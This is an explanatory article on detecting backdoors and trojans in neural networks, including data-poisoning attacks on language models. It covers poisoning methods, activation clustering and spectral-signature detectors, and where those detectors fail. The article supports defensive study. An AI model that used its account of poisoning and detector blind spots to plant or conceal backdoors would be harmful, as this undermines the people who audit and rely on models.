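# Detecting backdoors and trojans from the shape of internal activations

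## What a backdoor is and what a detector has to work with

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behaviour that an attacker puts into a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the model behaves as its owner expects. These models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on thousands to billions of numerical weights that a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. Reading the weights tells an engineer little about what the network will do in a given case. Ordinary testing does not help much either, because the test inputs do not contain the trigger. One line of research therefore looks at what happens inside the network while it processes an input. Researchers hope that a trojaned network handles its trigger in a distinctive way, and that the difference has a geometric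 form a defender can find without knowing the trigger.

### How poisoned examples create a backdoor

Attackers usually insert backdoors through the training data. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a user who lacks the computing power to train a network and hires someone else to do it. The user specifies the design, receives the finished weights, and accepts them if the network scores well on images that the trainer has never seen. A dishonest trainer must therefore produce a network that contains the backdoor and still passes this check.

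Their main example was a network that finds and classifies US traffic signs. The attacker copies training photographs of stop signs, adds a small sticker to each sign (a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note), and changes the label from "stop" to "speed limit". These altered copies are the poisoned examples, and "speed limit" is the target class. The attacker mixes them with the ordinary photographs and trains the network as usual. The sticker is the only consistent difference between stop signs with the right label and those with the wrong one, so a network that fits both sets has in practice learned to respond to the sticker.

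The three trojaned networks classified between 90% and 94% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network without a backdoor. Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. With the bomb sticker as the trigger, however, accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a buyer who knew the normal accuracy for each class might have noticed. On an easier task, recognizing handwritten digits with a single bright pixel as the trigger, error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points and the backdoor almost never failed.

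Retraining the last layers of a trojaned network on only clean images of Swedish signs did not remove the traffic-sign backdoor. The new network scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger.

In a clean-label attack, the attacker can add training images but cannot control their labels. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) distinguishes these attacks from corrupted-label attacks like the one in *BadNets*. The attacker usually puts the trigger on images that already belong to the target class, so a person checking the labels finds nothing wrong. This is harder than a corrupted-label attack because the network can classify such images by their ordinary features and ignore the trigger. The attacker can distort those features first, so that the trigger is the easiest thing to learn from.

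The difference between corrupted-label and clean-label attacks matters a good deal for detection. After a corrupted-label attack, the "speed limit" class contains real speed-limit signs and stop signs with stickers. We can reasonably expect the network to process these two groups differently even though it gives them the same label. Researchers use the term latent separability for the expectation that poisoned and clean examples with the same label form separate groups inside the network. A clean-label attack gives less reason to expect this separation because every image in the class is correctly labeled.

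The digit attack succeeded when poisoned examples made up 10% of the training set, but later attacks on language models needed a far smaller share. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and added documents that began with ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in random gibberish. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked at every model size with 250, and the models then produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. For the largest model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

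### Activations as points in a space

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer consists of units (neurons), and each unit produces a number, its activation. In the simplest design a layer takes the list of activations from the layer before it, *a*₍ᵢ₋₁₎, and computes

*a*ᵢ = φ(*W*ᵢ *a*₍ᵢ₋₁₎ + *b*ᵢ),

where the matrix *W*ᵢ and the list *b*ᵢ hold the parameters that training has set, and φ is a fixed function that bends the result so that stacked layers can do more than one layer could. The digit network in *BadNets* has a layer of 512 units just before its output. Any image therefore yields 512 numbers at that layer, and those numbers are the image's representation there. They also work as coordinates: each image becomes a point in a space with 512 dimensions, and a set of images becomes a cloud of points.

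Distances and directions in 512 dimensions behave much as they do in three. Two images that the network treats alike have points that lie close together. Near the output, images of the same class tend to cluster, because the final step has to tell the classes apart with a fairly simple calculation on those coordinates. The same is true of language models, except that each word or word fragment has its own point at every layer, so the defender must also choose which position in the text to examine.

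A backdoor might change the shape of such a cloud in several ways. If the points of one class fall into two separate clumps, the smaller clump may be the poisoned examples; clustering methods search for that split. The poisoned points may instead overlap with the clean ones but all be shifted slightly in the same direction. This stretches the cloud, so its variance (the average squared distance from the centre) is unusually large along that line. Points may also lie around a ring with an empty middle, as photographs of an object might if the camera circled it. Neither a clump nor a single direction describes a ring, so finding one takes tools from topology. Backdoor research mostly applies these tools with the neurons, rather than the images, as the points.

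An early experiment by Gu and colleagues found that a backdoor can leave a mark on a network's activations. They averaged the activations in the last convolutional layer of a traffic-sign network, once over clean images and once over images with the trigger. (A convolutional layer applies the same small pattern-matchers all over an image.) Three groups of neurons were active only when the trigger was present, and the trigger did not affect the rest. In geometric terms, the trigger moves the point representing an image's activations along a few axes and leaves its other coordinates unchanged, which is close to the easiest case for a defender. But Gu and colleagues knew the trigger, so they could compare the two averages directly. A defender has to find those axes without knowing the trigger, among many others that respond to ordinary features such as the colour red or the edge of a sign.

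Backdoors are indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data unless the defender assumes something about the attack, according to a result cited in the US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025). Every method that looks for a shape in the activations makes such an assumption. One is latent separability, which an attacker can try to make false if they know the defender relies on it.

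### Three questions and what the defender holds

"Backdoor detection" covers at least three tasks: identifying poisoned training examples, determining whether a finished model is trojaned, and determining whether an incoming input is triggering a backdoor. The literature does not always distinguish between them, and the terminology can be confusing. Guo and colleagues call the third task "data level" detection, a phrase that many readers would take to mean the training data.

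A defender who searches for poisoned training examples has the training set and normally trains the network too. In *SCR* (2026), a detector for poisoned images, the defender has every training image with its label, chooses the network and the training method, and holds a small set of labelled images known to be clean. The defender does not know the trigger, the target class, what share of the images is poisoned, or whether any are. This is still a strong position, because any poisoned examples are in the training set the defender already has.

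A defender who downloads a finished model has only its parameters, whereas one who trains it also has the data and the training algorithm, according to *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), a paper on removing backdoors from language models. Sometimes the defender lacks even the parameters. In *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026), the defender has the model's raw predictions, a few harmless images, and the frequency of each kind of object in the training data. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) assumes no data, only the ability to query the last part of the network and see the resulting scores.

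Some defenders of this kind make up for the missing data by training a detector on other models. In *ArcGen* (2025), the defender knows roughly what the training data looked like and uses that knowledge to train a collection of benign and trojaned models, so that a detector can learn to tell them apart. TrojAI, a competition run by the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, supplied such collections, with each model labelled clean or trojaned. According to its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme concentrated on finished models because organisations often get theirs from outside suppliers and cannot see how the suppliers trained them.

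Other defenders check inputs while the model is in use. In *SpecGuard* (2026), the defender runs a language-model service in which a small "draft" model guesses the next few words and the main model accepts or rejects them. The defender logs those decisions and learns the normal acceptance rate from some ordinary traffic. A draft model that has never learned the backdoor should guess badly when the main model starts to produce the attacker's output. This defender has no poisoned examples or training data but, unlike the buyer, receives the trigger if the attacker uses the backdoor. The check also has to be quick. Guo and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which needs a verdict while it is on the road.

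A method built for one of these jobs can fail completely at another. For example, a defender can find poisoned training images by looking for a second cluster of activations within a class, because the poisoned images are in the training set. The same method has no such cluster to find when the defender has only a downloaded model and fifty clean photographs. None of the photographs carries the trigger, so none produces activations where triggered images would, even if the model is trojaned. Live inputs may include a triggered one, but perhaps only one, which can't form a cluster. The defender can then only check whether its activations are unusually far from those of clean inputs, which is also true of many harmless inputs.

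A correct verdict that a model is trojaned does not tell its developers which training examples to delete. An input monitor can raise no alarms for a year because the attacker has not yet used the trigger, so the lack of alarms is poor evidence that the model is clean. A detector's success rate therefore means little unless we know what its user had to work with.

### Measuring the attack and the detector

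The attack success rate measures how well the backdoor works. For a classifier, the tester adds the trigger to test images from every class except the target class and counts the share that the network assigns to the target class:

attack success rate = (triggered images classified as the target) / (all triggered images tested).

The exclusion matters because a network that labels a real speed-limit sign as a speed limit is correct. Text needs a different version of the attack success rate. Souly and colleagues trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and measured the share of triggered texts in which it switched. They also measured precision in two ways, both of which an attacker wants to be high as well: how often the model stayed in English without the trigger, and how often it did so after a similar but different phrase.

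Most detectors produce a score, where higher means more suspicious, and the user chooses the threshold above which to raise an alarm. A lower threshold catches more trojaned models but also flags more clean ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of trojaned models caught against the share of clean models wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold. The area under it, the ROC-AUC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen trojaned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. For example, if two trojaned models score 0.9 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the trojaned model scores higher in five of the six trojaned-clean pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. The same measure works for detectors that score training examples or live inputs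 instead of models.

TrojAI adopted ROC-AUC after problems with cross-entropy, which it used in its early rounds and which penalizes confident wrong answers very heavily. Reese and colleagues report that teams put a lot of effort into adjusting their stated probabilities, and that some simply capped them to avoid the worst penalties. This effort no longer helped under ROC-AUC, which depends only on how the probabilities rank the models.

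ROC-AUC doesn't account for how rare backdoors are. If 10 of 1,000 models are trojaned, a detector that catches 95% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones will, on average, catch 9.5 of the 10 and flag 49.5 of the 990 clean models. Only about one in six of its 59 alarms is correct, yet its ROC-AUC is at least 0.90 whatever the rest of its curve looks like. For half the alarms to be correct, the share of clean models it flags would have to fall from 5% to just under 1%.

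With 500 trojaned models in the 1,000, the same detector would raise 500 alarms and 475 would be right. That is close to the mix in TrojAI, where roughly half of the 19,264 models contained trojans. An even split is sensible for comparing detectors, but it is a poor guide to the alarms a buyer would face. Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers are not currently turning up in the wild, and that running TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. The assumed rate of one trojaned model in a hundred may well be too high.

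The imbalance can be even greater in training data. The 250 documents that compromised the 13-billion-parameter model held about 420,000 tokens (words or word fragments) in a training set of 260 billion. A filter that wrongly flagged 5% of the clean text would discard about 13 billion tokens to catch them. A developer with text to spare might accept that loss, but a buyer can hardly reject fifty sound models to avoid ten bad ones without first investigating each alarm.

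## Activation clustering: splitting each class in two

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, published in November 2018 by Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, a team based mostly at IBM, describes a way to find poisoned training examples without any data known to be clean. The method relies on latent separability, the idea that poisoned and clean examples with the same label should produce different activations. For example, a stop sign with a sticker and a real speed-limit sign may both be labeled as speed-limit signs, but for different reasons, so their activations should differ.

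The attacker may have altered some of the training examples and their labels, but the defender controls the training. Activation clustering needs no trusted data, which was an advance because some earlier defences needed between 10,000 and 60,000 verified images for a task as simple as recognizing handwritten digits.

### From activations to two clusters

The defender trains the network on the untrusted data, then runs every training example through it and records the activations of the last hidden layer. Chen and colleagues found that detection on handwritten digits worked better when they used only this layer than when they included others. Early layers respond to low-level features, which probably add more noise than information about the backdoor.

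The defender then groups the recorded activations by label and analyzes each class separately. Otherwise, the largest gaps among the activations would be those between classes, such as stop signs and yield signs.

Each point may still have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and in spaces that large the distances between points become more alike, which makes clustering unreliable. Chen and colleagues therefore reduce each point to 10 coordinates with independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for coordinates that are as statistically independent as possible. ICA worked better than the more common principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the points are most spread out. They don't explain why, but one plausible reason is that ICA favours coordinates whose values don't follow a bell curve, such as one on which a tenth of the points sit well away from the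 rest. Using 6 or 14 coordinates made little difference.

The last step is 2-means clustering. The algorithm places two provisional centres, assigns every point to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. It is looking for the two clusters *C*₁ and *C*₂, with averages *m*₁ and *m*₂, that minimize

Σ₍ₓ ᵢₙ C₁₎ ‖*x* − *m*₁‖² + Σ₍ₓ ᵢₙ C₂₎ ‖*x* − *m*₂‖²,

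the total squared distance from the points to their own centre.

This procedure always returns two clusters. Given points spread evenly along a line from 0 to 10, it splits them at 5, although there is no gap there. It therefore splits every clean class too, and the defender still has to decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

### Three ways to judge the clusters

Chen and colleagues propose three tests. The most direct one, exclusionary reclassification, is to remove a suspect cluster, train a new network on the remaining data, and have the new network classify the removed examples. Let *l* be the number of removed examples it assigns to their training label, and *p* the number it assigns to the most common other class. The score is *l*/*p*, and by default the defender treats a cluster as poisoned if the score is below 1. Suppose the cluster consists of stickered stop signs labelled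 "speed limit". The new network hasn't learned to associate the sticker with that label, so it classifies most of them as stop signs and the score is close to 0. The defender also learns which class the attacker took the images from.

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so the relative size test only compares the sizes of the two clusters. If poison makes up 10% of a class and the clustering works, one cluster should hold about 10% of the examples. Clean classes tend to split more evenly. A defender who believes an attacker could have poisoned at most 20% of a class, for example, can flag any cluster smaller than that.

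The third test uses the silhouette score, a standard measure of how well separated clusters are. For one point, let *a* be its average distance to the other points in its own cluster and *b* its average distance to the points in the other cluster. Then

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*),

and the score for the class is the average of *s* over all its points. It runs from −1 to 1. A point at an average distance of 4 from its own cluster and 5 from the other scores 0.2. The reasoning is that two clusters describe a poisoned class well and a clean class badly, so a high score suggests poison, and the smaller cluster is then the suspect. Without clean data to calibrate on, Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. That is very low. A common rule of thumb treats even 0.25 as weak evidence of clusters, although high scores are harder to reach when points have many coordinates.

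### The original experiments

Chen and colleagues tested the method on two image datasets and one text dataset. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the trigger was a small pattern of inverted pixels in the bottom-right corner, and each poisoned image carried the label of the next digit (a 9 became a 0). With 10% of each class poisoned, clustering the activations separated poisoned from clean examples with 99.97% accuracy, and results were nearly identical at 15% and 33%. Clustering the raw pixels at 10% gave 58.6%, which is worse than declaring everything clean, so the separation comes from what the network has learned.

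Chen and colleagues repeated the stop-sign attack from *BadNets* on LISA, a dataset of traffic signs cut from video taken by a moving car. The trigger was a Post-it-like square. Activation clustering detected the poisoned samples with 100% accuracy at poisoning rates of 15% and 33%. At 10% or below, the model did not learn the backdoor. For text, they added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and labelled them negative. Detection accuracy was again 100%, with 10% of the negative class poisoned.

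Chen and colleagues also tested the method on classes with natural subgroups. They merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into a single class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s, so 2-means could have split the class by digit or by the source of the poison. It instead separated poisoned from clean data with 99.9% accuracy. In LISA, the warning sign class includes signs for pedestrian crossings and dips in the road, among others. They poisoned this class with both stop signs and speed limit signs, and the method was 100% accurate.

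Their explanation is that the network must learn to tell a 4 from a 7 but does not need to learn the differences between 7, 8 and 9 once those share a label. A plot of the activations fits this explanation: the poisoned 4s, 5s and 6s lie near the genuine ones, while the 7s, 8s and 9s are much less well separated. The argument depends on the poison coming from a different class, so it does not cover clean-label attacks.

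These accuracy figures measure how well the two clusters separate poisoned samples from clean ones. Chen and colleagues also compared their three tests for deciding which classes contain poison, using ten classes, each in a poisoned and a clean version. The retraining test worked on all of them. Poisoned clusters scored at most 0.13, and clean ones scored at least 3.54.

The other two tests separated poisoned classes from clean ones much less clearly. Clean classes split as unevenly as 70 to 30, while the poisoned warning-sign class, which was 30% poison, split 71 to 29. Silhouette scores ran from 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned classes and from 0.07 to 0.11 for clean ones, and the warning-sign class scored 0.09 with or without poison. A threshold of 0.12 would have caught eight of the ten poisoned classes and flagged no clean ones, but a threshold of 0.10 would have flagged three clean classes.

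A person can also inspect the clusters. For images, Chen and colleagues suggest a mosaic or an average of each cluster, and for text a list of its main topics. The smaller cluster of "negative" reviews had 479 members, and its topics included the signature, "good" and "fun". After finding the poison, the defender can delete it and retrain from scratch, or correct the labels and continue training. On the digits, continued training took 14 passes through the relabelled examples, compared with 80 passes through the full dataset for retraining. It reduced the error on a mix of clean and triggered images to at most 1.6%, from 31% to 35% depending on the class.

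Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way for an attacker who does not control training to evade the method, because the poisoned images would have to produce activations like those of the target class in whatever network the defender chose. Researchers have since designed attacks intended to produce this resemblance.

### When a small cluster is innocent, and when poison is not small

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 images in a traffic-sign class are poisoned. If the clustering works, it splits the class into groups of about 900 and 100, and a defender who flags clusters holding less than 20% of the class will flag the smaller one. But a class of 1,000 genuine stop signs, 100 of them photographed at night, may also split 900 to 100, and the size test would then flag the night images. The silhouette score may not help, because night images can be as clearly separated from the rest as poisoned ones.

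Retraining is more likely to work. A network trained only on daytime stop signs will probably still recognize most of the night ones, which gives a score well above 1. But if it classifies 60 of the 100 night signs as warning signs and 40 as stop signs, the score is 40/60, or 0.67, and the defender discards good data that the network evidently needed.

Whether such a split occurs depends on how much of the difference between day and night remains in the last hidden layer. The experiment with merged digits suggests that a network can drop distinctions it does not need, but that was one simple dataset. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) combined the method with one that looks for a single direction of unusual variance, and also reported results for clustering alone. The size test flagged any cluster with at most 35% of its class.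 Tamang ran it on a clean copy of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, in five training runs that differed only in their random seed. It flagged 1,731 of the 50,000 training images in one run, 1,499 in another and none in the other three. Tamang suggests natural subgroups or near-duplicate images as a possible cause but did not confirm it.

The size test can also miss poison because there is too much of it. Chen and colleagues give the poisoning rate as a share of the target class, whereas Tamang gives it as a share of the whole training set, and the two can be far apart. If the target class originally made up a share *q* of the data, and the attacker moves a share *p* into it from other classes, the poisoned share of the class becomes

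*p* / (*q* + *p*).

Each CIFAR-10 class is 10% of the data, so poisoning 1% of the training set makes the target class 9% poison, 5% makes it 33%, and 10% makes it 50%. With the 35% cut-off, Tamang's test caught 92% of the poisoned images at the 1% rate, 96% at 5% and none at 10%, where the backdoor worked on 97% of triggered images. On chest X-rays, where the target class was at most 28% poison, the test caught at least 99.5% of the poisoned images. Tamang did not check whether the two clusters at the 10% rate on CIFAR-10 separated the poisoned images from the clean ones. If they did, a better rule for judging clusters could still have found the poison.

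With a thousand equal classes, moving 1% of the data into one class would make that class 91% poison, so the smaller cluster would be the clean one. But the class would be eleven times its normal size, which would be easy to notice.

At the other extreme, poisoned examples may be too rare for 2-means to isolate. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) tested the method on models that process computer code, and the smallest cluster held 5.96% of the examples, many times the poisoned share.

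### Subtle triggers and harder images

The triggers in the original experiments were easy to see. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019) describes a test with a much fainter one. The attack added 1,000 aeroplane images labelled "bird" to the CIFAR-10 training set, each with one pixel's colour slightly changed. The experimenters gave activation clustering two large advantages by applying it only to the "bird" class and always removing the cluster with more of the poison.

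The method caught 62% of the poisoned images when the pixel changed by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 85% when it changed by 0.40. At 0.40, however, the discarded cluster also contained about 1,800 of the 5,000 genuine birds, so roughly two thirds of the discarded images were clean.

The poisoned points did lie close together in this experiment, but clean points surrounded them. 2-means separates its two clusters with a flat boundary halfway between their centres, so it cannot isolate a group surrounded by other points. A more flexible clustering method, which used all the activations and determined the number of clusters automatically, did far better when combined with a check on whether blurring an image changed its predicted label. Together, they caught at least 96% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged at most 0.4% of the clean ones. In one run, the clustering method found 18 clusters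 across the ten classes, and only one cluster was poisoned, so at least some clean classes in CIFAR-10 do not form a single group. All the defences in the comparison, including activation clustering, performed well against more visible triggers.

The defender still has to pick the right class. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* calls the retraining test effective but impractical when there are many classes. The silhouette score takes much less computation. *PiDAn* (2022), which proposes a rival detector, tested the score on 20 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and on 43 classes of German traffic signs. The table gives the share of classes flagged at three thresholds within the recommended range, for ordinary visible triggers like those in *BadNets*.

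| Silhouette threshold | ImageNet, poisoned classes | ImageNet, clean classes | German signs, poisoned classes | German signs, clean classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 51.0% | 38.4% | 100.0% | 59.5% |
| 0.12 | 8.0% | 19.5% | 66.7% | 32.4% |
| 0.15 | 3.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 18.8% |

At a silhouette threshold of 0.12, a clean ImageNet class was more than twice as likely to raise an alarm as a poisoned one. Researchers promoting a competing method have little reason to tune the older one carefully, but these are the thresholds that Chen and colleagues recommended. The silhouette score mostly failed to show which classes to inspect, though the clusters themselves were still useful. On ImageNet, they identified 80% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 7% of the clean ones.

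### Triggers that no attacker planted

A network can have a trigger-like weakness, known as a natural trojan, without any poisoned examples. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched ordinary, publicly available networks for natural trojans. They found a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, less than 1% of the picture, that made one ImageNet network assign 94% of 50,000 test images to the same wrong class.

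They then tested activation clustering on 20 ImageNet networks to see whether it could detect inputs carrying these triggers. For each network they computed silhouette scores for sets of clean images and for sets that also contained triggered ones. The scores overlapped heavily, and many of the highest came from clean sets, so no threshold would have separated the two kinds of set. The result was the same for small patches and for triggers that altered the style of the whole image.

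Tao and colleagues attribute this to how natural trojans work. A planted trigger is something foreign that the network has learned to associate with the target class, whereas a natural one exploits features the network already uses to recognize that class. Inputs with a natural trigger therefore have activations much like those of the class's genuine members. This is a weakness in using silhouette scores to check inputs to a finished model, where a natural trigger can do the same damage as a planted one. The result isn't evidence against activation clustering as a filter for training data, because these networks' training data contained no poisoned examples to find.

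## Spectral signatures: one direction of unusual variance

Activation clustering struggles when clean points surround the poisoned ones, as they did in the attack that changed one pixel of each aeroplane photograph. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) proposed a test that looks for a single direction in which poisoned examples have increased the variance of a class's activations. As with activation clustering, the defender trains the network on the untrusted data and needs no clean examples, but must supply an upper limit on how much of the data might be poisoned.

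### Scoring examples along one line

The defender trains a network on the untrusted data, then records its late-layer representations of all the examples that share a label. The defender then subtracts the average representation from each one to centre them on zero.

The next step is to find the direction in which this cloud is widest. The covariance of two coordinates is positive if examples with a high value on one tend to have a high value on the other, and close to zero if the two are unrelated. The covariance matrix, which contains the covariances between all pairs of coordinates, determines the variance along any line through the centre. The direction with the largest variance is the top singular vector of the centred data, which is also the first direction PCA would keep. Each singular vector has a singular value, whose square, divided by the number of examples, is the variance along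 that vector.

Let *r*ᵢ be the representation of example *i*, *r̄* the class average, and *v* the top singular vector, scaled to length 1. The example's outlier score is

*τ*ᵢ = ((*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) · *v*)²,

its squared distance from the average along that one line. For example, if 95 clean examples sit near 0 on the line and 5 poisoned ones near 10, the average is 0.5, so the clean examples score about 0.25 and the poisoned ones about 90. Squaring is needed because *v* may point either towards the poison or away from it.

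The defender then removes the highest-scoring examples. If at most a fraction ε of the class could be poisoned, the defender removes a fraction 1.5ε, to allow for clean examples that also score highly. The defender does this for every class and trains a new network from scratch on the remaining data.

Tran and colleagues expect a network to exaggerate the trigger's effect on the representation, because the trigger alone is enough to determine the label. In their tests, which fit this explanation, the method did not find the poison when applied to the images themselves. The learned representation was not enough by itself, since poisoned and clean examples still overlapped a good deal when ranked by its length.

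### How far apart the groups must be

Tran and colleagues also give a condition under which the top direction separates the two groups. Let *D* be the distribution of clean representations in a class and *W* the distribution of poisoned ones. A share 1 − ε of the class comes from *D* and a share ε, below one half, from *W*. Let μ_D and μ_W be the averages of the two groups, Δ = μ_D − μ_W the difference between them, and σ² a number that neither group's variance exceeds in any direction. Their lemma states that if

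‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

where ‖·‖ is ordinary distance, then some cut-off on the score puts less than a share ε of each group on the wrong side.

Suppose 5% of the class is poisoned. Then 6/0.05 is 120, and the averages must be at least √120σ, or about 11σ, apart. This is enough because of how variances combine. Along any direction, the variance of the whole class is the weighted average of the two groups' own variances, plus a term for the gap between them. Along the line that joins the averages, this extra term is

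ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² = 0.05 × 0.95 × 120σ² = 5.7σ².

The gap between the averages adds no variance in directions perpendicular to the line joining them, so the variance in those directions is at most σ². The direction of greatest variance has a variance of at least 5.7σ², so for these numbers it must lie within about 25 degrees of that line. Along this direction, the averages are still almost 10σ apart.

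The last step uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for every distribution: at most 1/*k*² of the points lie more than *k* standard deviations from their average. So at most 5% of either group can be more than about 4.5σ from its own average. The margins for the two groups take up about 9σ of the gap. The remaining 1σ is needed because the score measures distance from the average of the whole class, not the clean average.

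The required distance grows as the poison gets rarer, reaching about 24σ at 1%. A version of the lemma for finite datasets requires a somewhat wider gap, 14σ at 5%, and a number of examples that grows with the number of coordinates. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because Chebyshev's inequality allows for the worst possible distribution, and most real ones have far fewer extreme points.

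### The CIFAR-10 experiments

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each class. The attacker took images from one class, added a small mark (a single pixel, an X or an L), and put 250 or 500 of them into another class under the wrong label. The colour and position of the mark varied between attacks.

"Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks" reports the spread of the target class with and without the poison for two of these attacks. Adding marked planes to the bird class raised the largest singular value from 1,194 to 1,613, and adding marked cars to the cat class raised it from 1,017 to 1,884. The second-largest value rose much less, from 1,116 to 1,207 for birds and from 892 to 1,031 for cats. These figures are consistent with 500 added images per attack. If that count is right, the variance along the widest direction rose by about two thirds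 for birds and tripled for cats.

These figures also allow a rough check of the lemma. The poison moved the average of the bird class by 6.2 units. Poisoned images made up one eleventh of the class, so their own average must have been 11 times as far from the clean average, or about 68 units. That is 4 times the standard deviation of clean birds along the direction in which they vary most. The same calculation gives 5.6 times for cats. The lemma requires 8.1 times at this share of poison, but the method worked in both cases.

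| Attack | Poisoned images | Attack success before | Poisoned images left | Attack success after | Network trained on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planes labelled "bird" | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Planes labelled "bird" | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cars labelled "cat" | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Cars labelled "cat" | 500 | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The last column is the share of marked images that a network without a backdoor misclassifies as the target class. Across all 36 attacks on this type of network, the attack success rate after removal was at most 1.5 percentage points above that baseline, and accuracy on clean images stayed between 92% and 93%. The method left 57 poisoned images in the bird class, which were too few for the new network to learn the backdoor.

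Tran and colleagues reported results for the layer where the method removed the most poison on average. A defender can't choose a layer that way, but the method also worked at many of the other late layers.

### Harmless outliers and the guess at ε

The term ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² does not depend on whether an attacker is involved. Night photographs of stop signs, which can also mislead activation clustering, can therefore add as much variance to the class as poisoned images would and get the highest scores.

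Reviewers for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, raised this problem in their published reviews of *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018). One objected that Tran and colleagues had not tested the method on harmless outliers or on classes with very distinct subgroups, such as a "mammals" class made up of bears, dogs and cats. Reviewers also complained that the experiments used only one dataset and didn't include an attacker who knew about the defence.

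Tran and colleagues partly addressed this in the published paper by merging cats and dogs into a class called "pets" and poisoning it with cars. The method removed every poisoned image, and the attack success rate fell from at least 89.8% to at most 0.3%. But a network that gives cats and dogs the same label doesn't need to represent them differently, as Chen and colleagues found with merged digits. The "pets" experiment doesn't test the harder case of a small, harmless group that stays distinct.

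In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) showed how closely a trigger can resemble a natural feature. They pasted hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats and left the labels correct. Adding a hat to a photograph of something else then made the trained network more likely to classify it as a cat. Hats can plausibly appear in photographs, so it isn't obvious that a detector should flag them.

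The guess at ε can be too low or too high. If the defender allows for 250 poisoned images in a class but the attacker has added 500, removing 375 images leaves at least 125 poisoned ones. Hayase, Kong and colleagues found in *SPECTRE* (2021) that 125 images with a single-pixel trigger can produce an attack success rate of 63%.

Overestimating the number of poisoned examples wastes clean data, and the method removes examples from every class, including those without poison. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, ran it on an unpoisoned copy of CIFAR-10. It discarded 15% of the images, and accuracy fell from 92.0% to 90.9%. That loss is fairly small, but it brings no benefit, and the defender still doesn't know whether there was an attack.

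Tamang avoided the guess by measuring only how well the scores ranked the images. With 1%, 5% and 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set poisoned, the ROC-AUC was 0.934, 0.811 and 0.545. These figures understate the method's performance because Tamang converted each score to a rank within its class before pooling the classes, so the top-ranked images of the nine clean classes counted as errors. Even a perfect ranking within the target class would have given only about 0.96, 0.85 and 0.78. The method came close to this maximum at the two lower rates and failed only at 10%.

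At that rate, half of the target class was poisoned. The class average then lies midway between the two groups, so both are equally far from it and get similar squared scores. This is why the lemma requires ε to be below one half.

The method also fails if the poisoned examples have no common shift. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) tested it on poisoned code with no explicit trigger. Even with 20% of the data poisoned, the method's best F1 score (which combines the share of poisoned examples caught with the share of flagged examples that are actually poisoned) was 0.34 out of 1.

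### SPECTRE: measuring spread against clean data

The direction of greatest variance in a class may have nothing to do with poison. Suppose clean representations have a variance of 100 along one axis, perhaps because the photographs differ in brightness, and a variance of 1 along another. If poisoned examples make up 5% of the class and sit 8 units from the clean average on the second axis, they add 0.05 × 0.95 × 64, or about 3, to the variance there. The total of about 4 is far below 100, so the top singular vector lies along the first axis and the scores miss the poison. Yet the poisoned examples would be easy to detect on the second axis, where they are 8 standard deviations from the clean average.

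The remedy is to divide each coordinate by its standard deviation in the clean data, which statisticians call whitening. Both axes then have a clean variance of 1, and the second, with a total variance of 4, becomes the widest. When coordinates are correlated, whitening uses the full covariance matrix and maps a representation *r* to Σ̂^(−1/2)(*r* − μ̂), where μ̂ and Σ̂ are the estimated clean mean and covariance.

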